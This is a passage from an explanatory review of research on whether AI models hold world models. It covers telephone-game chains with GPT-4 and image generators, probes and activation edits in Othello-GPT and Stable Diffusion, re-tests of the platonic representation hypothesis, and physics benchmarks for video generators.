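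The researchers ran four chains of 500 steps per object and compared the results with data from people who had adjusted colours with a slider. They also asked GPT-4 for a colour outright, asked it to accept or reject random colours, and had it fill in one missing number at a time. The chain of choices came closest to people's distributions for four of the six objects. For lemon, the distance between GPT-4's most typical colour and people's was 13.5 when the researchers asked outright and 3.2 with the chain. A model may therefore have better information about colour than its direct answer suggests, which is another reason to distrust a model's account of itself.

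The match with people was still poor. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the chain's distances from the human distributions ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, since the researchers divided the colours into 1,800 cells and each chain supplied only 500 samples. GPT-4 had learned from text roughly where a lemon's colour lies, but the spread of its answers looked little like the human one.

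Kumar and colleagues used the method to compare pictures with language. They recruited 348 people to work with seven-by-seven grids of red and white tiles. In the visual chains, each participant studied a grid for five seconds and then reproduced it from memory. In the mixed chains, one participant described the grid in words and the next drew a grid from the description. They ran 100 chains of each kind for ten visual steps, and did the same with GPT-4.

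The researchers ran both kinds of chain because a participant may have one prior for pictures and another for words. If the two priors are the same, adding a language step doesn't change where the chain settles. In people, adding the step changed the result a great deal. The grids became simpler, with more stripes, squares and checkerboards, which are easy to put into words. GPT-4's grids also became simpler, but significantly less so on all three measures of complexity, and those from its purely visual chains were already easy to describe. The researchers concluded that pictures and language are more separable in people than in GPT-4, and suggested that human vision may differ because it evolved to guide a moving body long before anyone talked.

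That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In the "purely visual" chains, GPT-4 wrote out each grid as rows of ones and zeros, so its answer was already text. It also changed more tiles per step than people did, even though it had the grid in front of it and they worked from memory. Some of its chains may have drifted because it misread the grid, and we could learn little from that drift about what it expects grids to look like. The experiment is valuable mainly because it gave people and a model nearly the same task. It tested a model from 2023, and the researchers warned that realistic pictures and longer chains might give different results.

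### The telephone game with closed systems

Companies rarely let outsiders examine the parameters of their best models, but anyone with access can run a chain. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, did so to find out which things multimodal systems connect with each other. They began with a description of two things side by side, such as a cow and a can of cola. The system drew the scene, described its drawing, drew a picture from that description, and continued for five rounds. The researchers repeated each game three times and used a language model to check whether both things were still in the description:

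F(A, B) = number of rounds with both A and B / (3 × 5)

Zhao and colleagues tested 400 pairs on OpenAI's combination of GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, and on systems from StepFun and Qwen. With OpenAI's system, 246 pairs broke up at some point. Among these, F was almost unrelated to how similar the two things are in meaning (a correlation of 0.05) or in appearance (−0.18). But the F values from different companies' systems correlated with each other at about 0.5. The researchers take this as a sign that different systems have learned similar connections between concepts, and perhaps similar facts about the world.

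The contrast between these correlations is less striking than it looks. The comparison with similarity left out the 154 pairs that never broke up, while the comparison between companies included them. Leaving them out removes the strongest connections, which tends to weaken any correlation. Some things are also hard to keep in a picture. In games that started with only one thing, it had vanished or changed after five rounds 26.4% of the time. If two things disappeared independently at that rate, 46% of games would lose at least one of them, even if the connection between the two wasn't weak. Systems from different companies could easily tend to lose the same objects.

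One result does support the researchers' interpretation. When they asked for an object displayed on a television screen, the combination broke up in 74% of cases, but this fell to 42.7% when they added a third concept linking the object to the television. That is hard to explain if each object survives or disappears independently. It fits a system that has learned which things appear together in pictures, though a system could learn this without learning why they do.

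### Lighthouses, mandalas and young dancers

Results have varied most widely in longer loops between an image generator and an image describer. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (*Patterns*, 2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected the generator Stable Diffusion XL to the vision-language model LLaVA. They ran each of 100 very different opening scenes for 100 rounds at seven levels of randomness in the describer, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended in a luxurious red room.

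By the end, the runs had moved far from their starting points and converged on familiar subjects such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. The researchers sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". The size of the changes from one round to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds. The researchers also continued some runs for 1,000 rounds. The picture reached by round 100 seemed to keep coming back, with occasional jumps to another motif, but they examined these longer runs only superficially. The cup example with 99% accurate drawings would also produce jumps after a long stable stretch, so they don't count against the idea that the loop has settled.

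The number 12 deserves some caution. The researchers chose it with a standard rule of thumb, stopping when more groups no longer improved the fit by much. The same rule gave roughly 15 to 20 groups for each level of randomness separately. A collection cannot contain fewer distinct motifs than one of its parts, so overlap between the levels, which is the researchers' explanation, cannot fully account for the drop. The count must depend partly on how finely the method divides the material. Some groups are also broad, and one covers landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The runs clearly lost most of their variety, but 12 is just a convenient number of groups for describing what was left.

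A year earlier, in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had started from 60 photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants, and passed them between GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 for 40 rounds. A child with a frisbee on a beach turned into robed figures under a cosmic mandala. By the end, only 40% of pictures still contained the original kind of subject. Fire hydrants disappeared especially often, while bathrooms often remained without the toilet. Pictures from different runs, though, were no more alike at the end than at the start. Most runs had calm stretches, defined as at least four consecutive comparisons of above-median similarity, before the pictures changed again. One run produced churches from round 18 to round 31, switched to a futuristic style for one round, and went back to churches.

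In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-NeXT describe the activity or emotion of people in photographs, then had Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw new pictures from the descriptions. After a single round, the pictures had drifted strongly toward younger and female-looking people. For photographs of dance and music, the share of younger people rose from 33% to 86%, and the share of people who looked female rose from 23% to 66%. In a collection of happy faces, the female-looking share rose from 59% to 92%. A LLaVA model judged age and gender in the new pictures, so bias in its judgements could account for part of the change.

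| | Hintze and colleagues | Conde and colleagues | Dogan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 invented scenes | 60 photographs of six subjects | Large photograph collections of people |
| Description | At most 50 "vivid, artistic" words | In the picture's own style, up to 1,000 tokens | Activity or emotion only, at most 50–60 words |
| Rounds | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Measure | Groups among the final descriptions | Average similarity between runs | Apparent age, skin tone or ethnicity, and gender |
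| Result | Shared motifs | No common drift | Younger and, especially for emotions, more female |

These differences in set-up could explain most of the disagreement. A 50-word caption leaves out most of a picture, and the generator fills the gaps with what its training made likely. The two full descriptions that Conde and colleagues quote are roughly 100 and 150 words long. Descriptions of this length leave fewer gaps, so the picture should depend less on the generator's prior and change more slowly. The wording of the request matters too. A describer told to be vivid and artistic will probably mention dramatic light whenever it can, so a lighthouse in a storm is an unsurprising result after a hundred rounds. Hintze and colleagues tried longer descriptions, but found that their similarity measure could not compare texts of different lengths.

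An average similarity can also miss shared motifs. If 60 runs end up spread evenly over 12 motifs, only about 7% of pairs share a motif. In the experiment by Conde and colleagues, 15% of pairs shared a subject at the start, because there were ten photographs of each subject. The average could therefore stay flat while every run moved to one of a few common motifs. The researchers didn't sort their final pictures into groups, so we don't know whether this happened.

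The drift after one round makes sense for a similar reason. LLaVA-NeXT usually wrote "person" or "they", so the description carried little information about gender, and Stable Diffusion had to supply it. In the cup example, a drawing that is right only 50% of the time gives the next participant no information, and the chain reaches the prior in one step. The direction of the drift also depends on the starting photographs. About 9% of the people in the sports photographs looked female, and after the loop about 20% did, which runs against the usual stereotype. A generator whose prior is less skewed toward men than the photographs would produce this result, even if most athletes in that prior are still men.

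### What a settled motif is evidence of

Hintze and colleagues suggest that the motifs their loop settles on come from stock photography and tourist pictures in the training data, though they did not test this by training models on different data. People photograph lighthouses in storms far more often than car parks in drizzle, and they post the best pictures. If Hintze and colleagues are right, the loop measures what people like to photograph, which is a fact about the world, but an indirect one. Chains of people also converge, so convergence alone doesn't show that a system lacks understanding. Conde and colleagues argue that people would at least keep an animal as an animal, while their loop often lost the subject entirely. This is plausible, but they ran no human chains to check it.

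A loop of two different models also has no single prior to reveal, so calling the lighthouse "what the AI expects" leaves unclear which model is meant. Suppose two participants take turns in the cup example, one with a prior of 80% for a handle and the other with a prior of 20%. With 90% accurate drawings, the chance of a handle settles at 59% after the first participant's turn and 41% after the second's, and neither figure matches either prior. In real loops, the two models' effects are even harder to separate. When Hintze and colleagues tried 16 combinations of generator and describer, the choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of generator only 0.2%. But Conde and colleagues found that slightly more was lost in drawing than in describing.

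Using one model to both draw and interpret pictures helps with this. *UniCorn* (2026) includes a test called UniCycle, with 1,401 items, in which such a model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about it. The score measures how much of the prompt the model recovers from its picture. This is a cleaner test of whether drawing and interpretation are consistent, but it stops after one pass, so it doesn't show where a long chain would settle. Even a single model could have different priors for words and for pictures, which Kumar and colleagues designed their mixed chains to detect.

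A more serious limit concerns the world model that Sutskever and others believe training produces. A prior over pictures gives the probability of each scene but not the rule for how scenes change, and a move to a more probable scene can be the opposite of what would happen in the world. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so photographs of glasses in mid-air are rare, and a loop that starts with one will probably put the glass back on the table within a few rounds. A real glass would keep falling, even though the loop's result correctly reflects how often people photograph falling glasses.

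The same method could in principle measure a model's expectations about change. An experimenter could show the model a scene and ask what it would look like a second later, then show only the later scene and ask what came before, and repeat this many times. If the model sampled its answers in proportion to their probability, the pairs of scenes would come to reflect its expectations about which scenes follow which. The picture loops described here did not measure this, because the model only had to reproduce the same scene in each round.

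## Measurements of what the networks hold inside

Conversations and picture loops show only a network's outputs, and very different internal states could produce the same drawing. Researchers who have a network's parameters can look for those states directly. Some have also compared the internal states of networks trained on pictures with those of networks trained on text, to see whether the two kinds of data lead to similar states.

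### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from another network's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video generator carries information about how far a glass stands from the edge of a table. With a linear probe, the simplest kind, she would:

1. Run the generator on several thousand scenes in which she knows the distance y, and record the activity h at one layer each time. This h is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers.
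2. Find the weights W and the constant b for which Wh + b comes closest to y, leaving the generator unchanged.
3. Use the same W and b to predict the distance in scenes that played no part in step 2.
4. Do all of this again with a generator of the same design whose parameters are still random.

Step 3 matters because a probe with a thousand weights can fit the labels of five hundred scenes perfectly even if the labels are random. Step 4 matters because even a random network passes on much of its input, so a probe may be working out the distance from the picture information that gets through. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the network's internal values, so if it does much better on the trained network than on the random one, training has put the distance into an easily readable form.

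The probe doesn't show that the generator does anything with the distance, since later layers may ignore it. To test for use, the researcher has to intervene. If the probe has a single output, w · h + b, the smallest change to the activity that moves its reading from y to y′ is:

h′ = h + ((y′ − y) / (w · w)) × w

She might change the probe's reading of the glass's position from 20 cm inside the edge to 5 cm beyond it, then let the generator continue from the edited state h′. The edit guarantees the new reading, so the evidence has to come from the video, where the glass should now fall and the lamp next to it should stay as it was. She should also try adding a random vector of the same length as the edit, to check whether any disturbance of that size makes the glass fall.

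### A board game and a robot on a grid

The best-known early use of both tools involved Othello, a game in which two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The training data contained no board, colours or rules. The trained network, Othello-GPT, proposed an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a network whose training data excluded every game starting with one particular move, out of the four possible, still proposed illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

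The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, a linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on the untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network but more than 25% wrong on the untrained one. Li and colleagues then adjusted the trained network's activity until the probe classified one square as a different colour, and checked whether the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board. They concluded that the board representation can control the predictions.

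A nonlinear probe leaves some doubt, since it might do part of the calculation itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same network. The choice of labels can decide whether a linear probe succeeds. Suppose a network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. A probe for "black" would fail because its weights would have to reverse every turn, and W is fixed. A probe for "belongs to the player about to move" would work throughout. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled boards, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

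For *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard at MIT trained a language model on programs for Karel, a robot that moves around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and can leave or pick up markers. Each training example gave five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by the program that turns each starting grid into its final one. The intermediate grids never appeared in the text. Jin and Rinard report that the model came to represent them anyway, so it must have learned what each instruction does.

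These worlds are very small, and a list of moves completely determines an Othello board. A photograph of a kitchen, by contrast, leaves out most of the kitchen, including the backs of the objects in it.

### Depth in a generator trained on flat pictures

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) applied the same tools to version 1 of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on flat pictures and captions without any depth measurements. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 steps from noise to finished image, and discarded those that were distorted or lacked depth, such as black-and-white comics. That left 246 pictures for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

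Nobody can measure distances in an imaginary street, so the labels came from two other networks. MiDaS estimates relative depth from a single picture, and TRACER outlines the object that stands out most. To score the probe's outline A against TRACER's outline B, the researchers used:

overlap = 2 × (area shared by A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

This score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. The depth score is the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

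| Source of the activity | Overlap, step 5 | Overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Network that turns the generator's compressed code into pixels | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained generator (best result) | not reported | 0.30 | not reported | 0.95 |

At step 5, a person looking at the unfinished picture sees little but noise, yet the probe could already recover the layout of a hotel room from the generator's activity. MiDaS could not find the depth in the same unfinished pictures until step 11. The generator's activity therefore contained the information well before it could be recovered from the image.

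Chen and colleagues then shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They adjusted the activity in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. Across 1,855 trials, the median overlap between the object in the new picture and the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. Shifting the whole depth map in a similar way gave a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures.

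These trials are better evidence about position than about distance. Both kinds moved things across the picture, so a network that represented only a flat layout of shapes might pass. Moving an object farther away tests depth more directly, but Chen and colleagues did this only in a few hand-edited examples. The generator sometimes blurred the more distant object, as a camera would. It also drew one object smaller, but the researchers had already shrunk that object in the edited depth map.

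The result meets two of Harding's conditions fairly well, since the activity carries information about the layout and the generator uses it. The condition that the state can be in error is harder to apply, because the generator invents its street and there are no real distances for the depth state to get wrong. The state resembles a plan for a picture more than a report on a scene. A fairer test would give the network footage of a real scene to continue, such as the glass on the clear shelf. A still picture also covers only half of a world model, the state at one moment. To study the other half, how that state changes, researchers need to probe a video generator for speed and support as well as depth, and check whether altering one of these in one frame changes the later frames in the right way.

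### The platonic representation hypothesis

If an image network and a text network both learn the structure of the world, their internal states should come to resemble each other, even though one was trained only on pixels and the other only on words. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They think images and text are two projections of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either converge on a shared statistical model of it. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside.

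"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar ways of arranging information. Each additional task a network has to do rules out some arrangements. If one arrangement is best, larger networks are more likely to reach it. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which narrows the choice further. The paper acknowledges that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

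The activity of two networks cannot be compared number by number, because the lists have different lengths and the positions in them mean different things. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They give captioned pictures to both networks, the picture to one and the caption to the other. For each item they find the k items whose activity is most similar within each network, and count how many the two networks have in common:

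score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

With k = 5, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a drinking glass in the vision network might be a tumbler, a jar, a vase, a bottle and an ice cube. The caption's nearest neighbours in the language model might be a tumbler, a jar, a straw, a waiter and a bar. Two of the five match, so the score for this item is 0.4. If the two sets of neighbours were unrelated, the expected score among n items would be k / (n − 1).

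Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision models. The second result is more interesting. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that models trained on the same data may grow alike by learning its quirks, but that agreement between models trained on different types of data is harder to explain this way.

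### Telling a text model to see or hear

Two of the hypothesis's proposers later found that the wording of a prompt can raise the agreement. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 language models trained only on text and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The researchers averaged each model's activity over the 128 tokens it wrote in response, then compared the averages with the activity of a vision network given the matching pictures and an audio network given the matching sound clips. Asking the largest model to imagine seeing raised its agreement with the vision network and lowered its agreement with the audio network, while asking it to imagine hearing had the opposite effects.

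The effect depends on what the model writes. When the researchers measured the activity before the model wrote anything, the cues lowered the agreement. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" and no cue, the model wrote that this is a local dish from Pattaya in Thailand, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When cued to see, the model wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

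Two controls show that agreement depends on the right sensory details. It fell when the researchers replaced the sensory words in the model's text with neutral ones, and when they added ten random visual words to each caption. The cue also had a small practical benefit. A text model answering yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone scored 67.14 when told to imagine seeing the scene and 64.78 without that instruction.

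The word "perceive" in the title overstates these results. Text contains a good deal of information about how things look, and a model asked to imagine a dish writes some of it down. It can add what the dish usually looks like but nothing about the plate in this photograph. In longer outputs, the cue to see also produced higher agreement with the audio network than a neutral prompt did. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because things that make sounds also have a visual appearance, but a longer and more concrete description may simply help with any comparison.

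### Re-tests in 2026

The scores are low. In a comparison between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters, the score for 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and k = 10 was 0.135, meaning the two models had between one and two of every ten neighbours in common. The score is about 14 times the chance level of 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the models are far from sharing a representation.

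Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for growing agreement came from the size of the networks. Measures that use all the similarities at once give higher scores to unrelated networks if their layers are wide. And since researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeated the whole search each time, and took the score T that only 5% of the results exceed. The corrected score is:

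max((observed score − T) / (1 − T), 0)

The correction lowered the correlation between the score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular overall measure, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. As language models became more capable, networks agreed more on which items are close to each other, but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, and found the same pattern when they compared video networks with language models.

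A second re-test casts more doubt on the original claim. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at 10 but searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures instead of 1,024. The score dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. In the small collection, the ten nearest items are the closest 1%, and two networks may agree because there is only one other picture of a car. In the large one, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they let k grow to 1% of the collection, the agreement held steady. They infer that the networks share broad categories but little fine detail.

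Finer tests are harder to pass, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Short captions don't fully explain the lower agreement between vision and language models. When the researchers wrote longer descriptions, agreement improved but leveled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the level of two networks of the same kind. One of their results complicates the contrast between broad and fine. Measured by the correlation between two networks' lists of distances, vision and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models across all pictures, but 77–85% inside single categories such as one breed of dog. The disagreement therefore can't lie only in the details within a category.

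Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether those stronger than the ones in the 2024 study follow its trend of growing agreement with vision models. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, they do not, and the old trend line predicts their agreement with DINOv2 worse than a simple average would. On the original study's tests of language prediction and common sense, the trend partly continues. The check did not vary the vision model, so better vision models might still raise the scores.

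In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) defend a larger claim than Gröger and colleagues do. They connect all the items in each network into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then count the links that the two trees share. This agreement survives the correction and generally grows with model size, which they interpret as convergence on a global scale. But the measure is less global than it looks, because every item's link to its nearest neighbour belongs to the tree, and these make up at least half of its links.

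They too find that distances agree much less. They multiply each shared link by a weight that depends on its length in the two networks, d₁ and d₂:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

At τ = 1, the most tolerant setting tested, a link that is twice as long in one network as in the other gets half credit. At the middle setting, τ = 0.01, a 1% difference removes about 63% of the credit. The strictness of the standard may therefore explain some of the failure on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues more broadly that the rival hypotheses rest on measures of different strength, applied with different numbers of items and neighbours. It proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of measures on which they agree.

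### What the shared structure is about

Counting neighbours doesn't tell anyone what the networks agree about. For vision networks alone, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, took 162 models and 22,248 pictures of objects from 1,854 categories. They broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, so that the similarity of pictures i and j is roughly:

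similarity(i, j) ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀

The values of w cannot be negative, so a dimension works like a property that a picture has to some degree, such as being food. The researchers then measured how reliably each of the 8,100 dimensions appeared in the other models, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for always. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated runs on a single model typically agreed at 0.84.

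Online volunteers looked at the top pictures for about a thousand of the dimensions. They could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, but only 4% of the most shared, 80% of which grouped pictures by kind of object or by kind and appearance together. This fits the finding of Koepke and colleagues that agreement is strongest for broad categories. But the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed just as much to its similarities as the shared ones did, so they are not noise. Neither a model's size nor its performance explained how many shared dimensions it had, which counts against the idea that better models converge.

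Why networks agree on categories such as food is a separate question. Alexei Efros, one of the researchers behind the April re-test, objected in Quanta Magazine to the choice of test items. Pictures and captions on Wikipedia are meant to contain much the same information, while a painting contains a great deal that no catalogue entry conveys. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago added that nobody knows what tests on a stranger collection would show. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, answered that scientists look for universals and that commonalities explain more than differences do. That is a good reason to study the cases where models agree, but a claim that models in general are converging must also hold in the other cases. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement,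 because it also depends on the test data.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share a structure with one another, and even with brain recordings, but deny that it must be the fundamental structure of reality. It might come from similar training methods, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions of life on Earth, where all the data originates. Human taste is another possible source, and may explain the stormy lighthouses in the picture loops. People tend to photograph and write about the same things, so two networks could converge on human interests and still have no representation of how a glass falls.

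*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a problem that even perfect data would not solve. Without an account of what determines a state's content, matching states in two networks might be a spurious correlation. The paper suggests that the hypothesis needs an analysis based on what the states do in a task. Shared neighbours are found without checking whether either network uses the arrangement or could be mistaken, and these are the two conditions that separate representation from mere information.

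The best answer comes from joining networks. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues in which a single linear map from a vision network into a language model was enough for the language model to caption pictures and answer questions about them. The projector in a vision-language model does a similar job. The language model uses the vision network's states here, and a linear map is too simple to do much of the processing itself. But the map has to be trained on examples, and Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks functioned similarly even though their internal states did not match. A successful join therefore shows that the vision network's states contain the information the language model needs, in a form it can use. It does not show whether the two networks had organised the world in the same way beforehand.

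## Tests of predicted motion and space

Most measurements inside networks concern a single moment, such as where the objects in a picture are. A world model also includes a rule for how things change, which researchers test by having a model predict what happens next and comparing the prediction with what happened.

Prediction is harder than description because the answer isn't in the input. A model describing a photograph of a ball above a floor can take the ball's position from the picture and the wording from captions in its training data. To continue the scene, it must give the ball a position in every later frame, and researchers can measure the error against a recording or a calculation.

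A realistic look doesn't make the outcome correct. If somebody drops a ball from a height h, it lands after a time t given by:

h = ½ × g × t², so g = 2h / t²

Under Earth's gravity (9.8 m/s²), a ball dropped from 1.25 m lands in about 0.5 seconds, or 12 frames at 24 frames a second. Suppose a generator makes a sharp, smooth video in which the ball takes 20 frames, or 0.83 seconds. That fall time implies a gravity of about 3.6 m/s², close to that of Mars, although no single frame looks wrong.

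The generator may have produced a correct fall in slow motion, which is common in films. The ball's position halfway through the fall helps to check this. At any playback speed, a falling ball covers a quarter of the height in the first half of the time, so it should be 31 cm down at frame 10. If it is 62 cm down, it is moving at a constant speed, and changing the playback speed cannot make that motion a correct fall.

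### Collisions learned from scratch

Outsiders rarely know which falls and collisions were in a commercial generator's training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own networks on simulated videos of coloured balls. In one set a ball crossed the screen at constant speed, in another two balls collided without losing energy, and in a third a ball flew sideways while falling. For each test, the network received three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the other 29. The researchers then measured the error in each ball's velocity.

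A network with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos of balls moving at constant speed, had an average error of 0.012 for balls with sizes and speeds inside the training range. The same measurement on the simulator's own videos gives 0.010, so the network had almost no room to improve. Outside the range, its error rose to 0.427. More data didn't reliably help a smaller network there, as its error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

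The networks failed to learn that a ball keeps its speed, a simple law that would have let them predict the motion of faster and slower balls. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network might make a slow ball turn round after the first few frames. After training on red balls and blue squares, it might turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the closest training example, and that colour matters most in determining which is closest, followed by size, velocity and shape.

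New combinations of familiar objects were easier. Each simulated scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically implausible when training covered six combinations, but 10% when it covered 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so both variety and quantity could have contributed to the improvement.

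These networks were trained only on a flat world of simple shapes. Web video shows objects moving at a huge range of speeds, so fewer everyday scenes fall outside the training range of a generator trained on it. The experiment shows that good predictions within the training range are weak evidence that a model has learned a law of motion, but it can't establish what the largest generators have learned.

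### Filmed experiments

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested models on scenes closer to everyday life. They filmed 66 small experiments from three angles, twice from each. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes and should stop the chain. The models received either the first three seconds of a recording or only the last frame of that clip, and generated the next five seconds. Most also received a description of the set-up that didn't reveal the outcome.

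The benchmark, Physics-IQ, scores where movement occurs, when it occurs, how much there is, and how closely the pixels match the recording. The measure for location is:

overlap = area where both videos show movement / area where at least one does

The video in which the ball takes 20 frames to land would score well on this measure, because the ball follows the right path, but badly on the measure that compares the videos frame by frame. Two real recordings of an experiment never match exactly, so the researchers compare the second take with the first and set its score at 100.

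The best model in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50%. In a video by another generator, Runway Gen 3, every frame is of high quality, but when somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

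Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models. With so few models, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been significant, so a moderate link remains possible. Sora scored low partly because it tended to cut to a new shot, even though the prompts specified a fixed camera.

Those scores are now out of date. By June 2026 the highest reported score was 62.6, according to Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, from a system that uses a separate world model to steer the video during generation. Rädsch and colleagues also checked the benchmark and found that, of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which affected the scores. They corrected both problems, gave every video equal weight, and tested six newer generators.

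| Generator | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Clearer prompts alone nearly doubled Sora 2's score on the original test, from 12.7 to 25.3, and much of the gain came from less unwanted camera movement. A low score can therefore reflect a misunderstood prompt rather than bad physics. With the original prompts, Sora 2's score had also fallen from 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, to 12.7 in April 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what changed, so a score for a closed system describes it only at the time of testing.

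The rise in Physics-IQ scores from 29.5 to 62.6 means that generated videos match recordings more closely. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether energy or momentum stays constant, and it can penalise a video for showing a different but physically possible outcome.

### Balls that climb too high

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, looked for the law behind generated motion. They gave nine image-to-video models pictures of a ball on a track or above a set of deflectors, kept the ball's start the same, and changed only the shape of the apparatus. Then they tracked the ball through more than 5,000 videos. On a track without friction, conservation of energy fixes the ball's speed v at height h:

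v² = v₀² + 2g × (h₀ − h)

Here v₀ and h₀ are the ball's speed and height at the start. If the ball starts from rest, v₀ is zero, and the right-hand side is negative at any height above h₀, whatever the value of g. Slow motion might explain why a ball takes 20 frames to fall, but not how it rolls over a barrier taller than its starting point. The generated balls cleared 43 of 49 such barriers, although the prompt specified only that the ball moved along the track under gravity.

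On wavy tracks, the balls sped up and slowed down with the dips and bumps, but on a long, steady slope they hardly gained speed. Their acceleration there was at most about a third of what their overall pace implied. Li and colleagues found that the balls' motion was best described as responding to the local slope but soon drifting back towards a preferred speed. A toy car with a motor moves like this, and it would also get over the barriers. The generators may therefore follow a wrong rule fairly consistently on the tracks.

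The bounces are harder to explain as strange but consistent physics. The researchers estimated how bouncy and slippery the deflectors were in each model's videos of a single bounce, then used those values to predict the same model's videos with three deflectors. If a model's physics were consistent, these values should have improved the predictions, but they did so for only one of the six models with enough usable bounces. Even values fitted directly to the three-deflector videos left errors of 15 to 74 degrees in the ball's direction.

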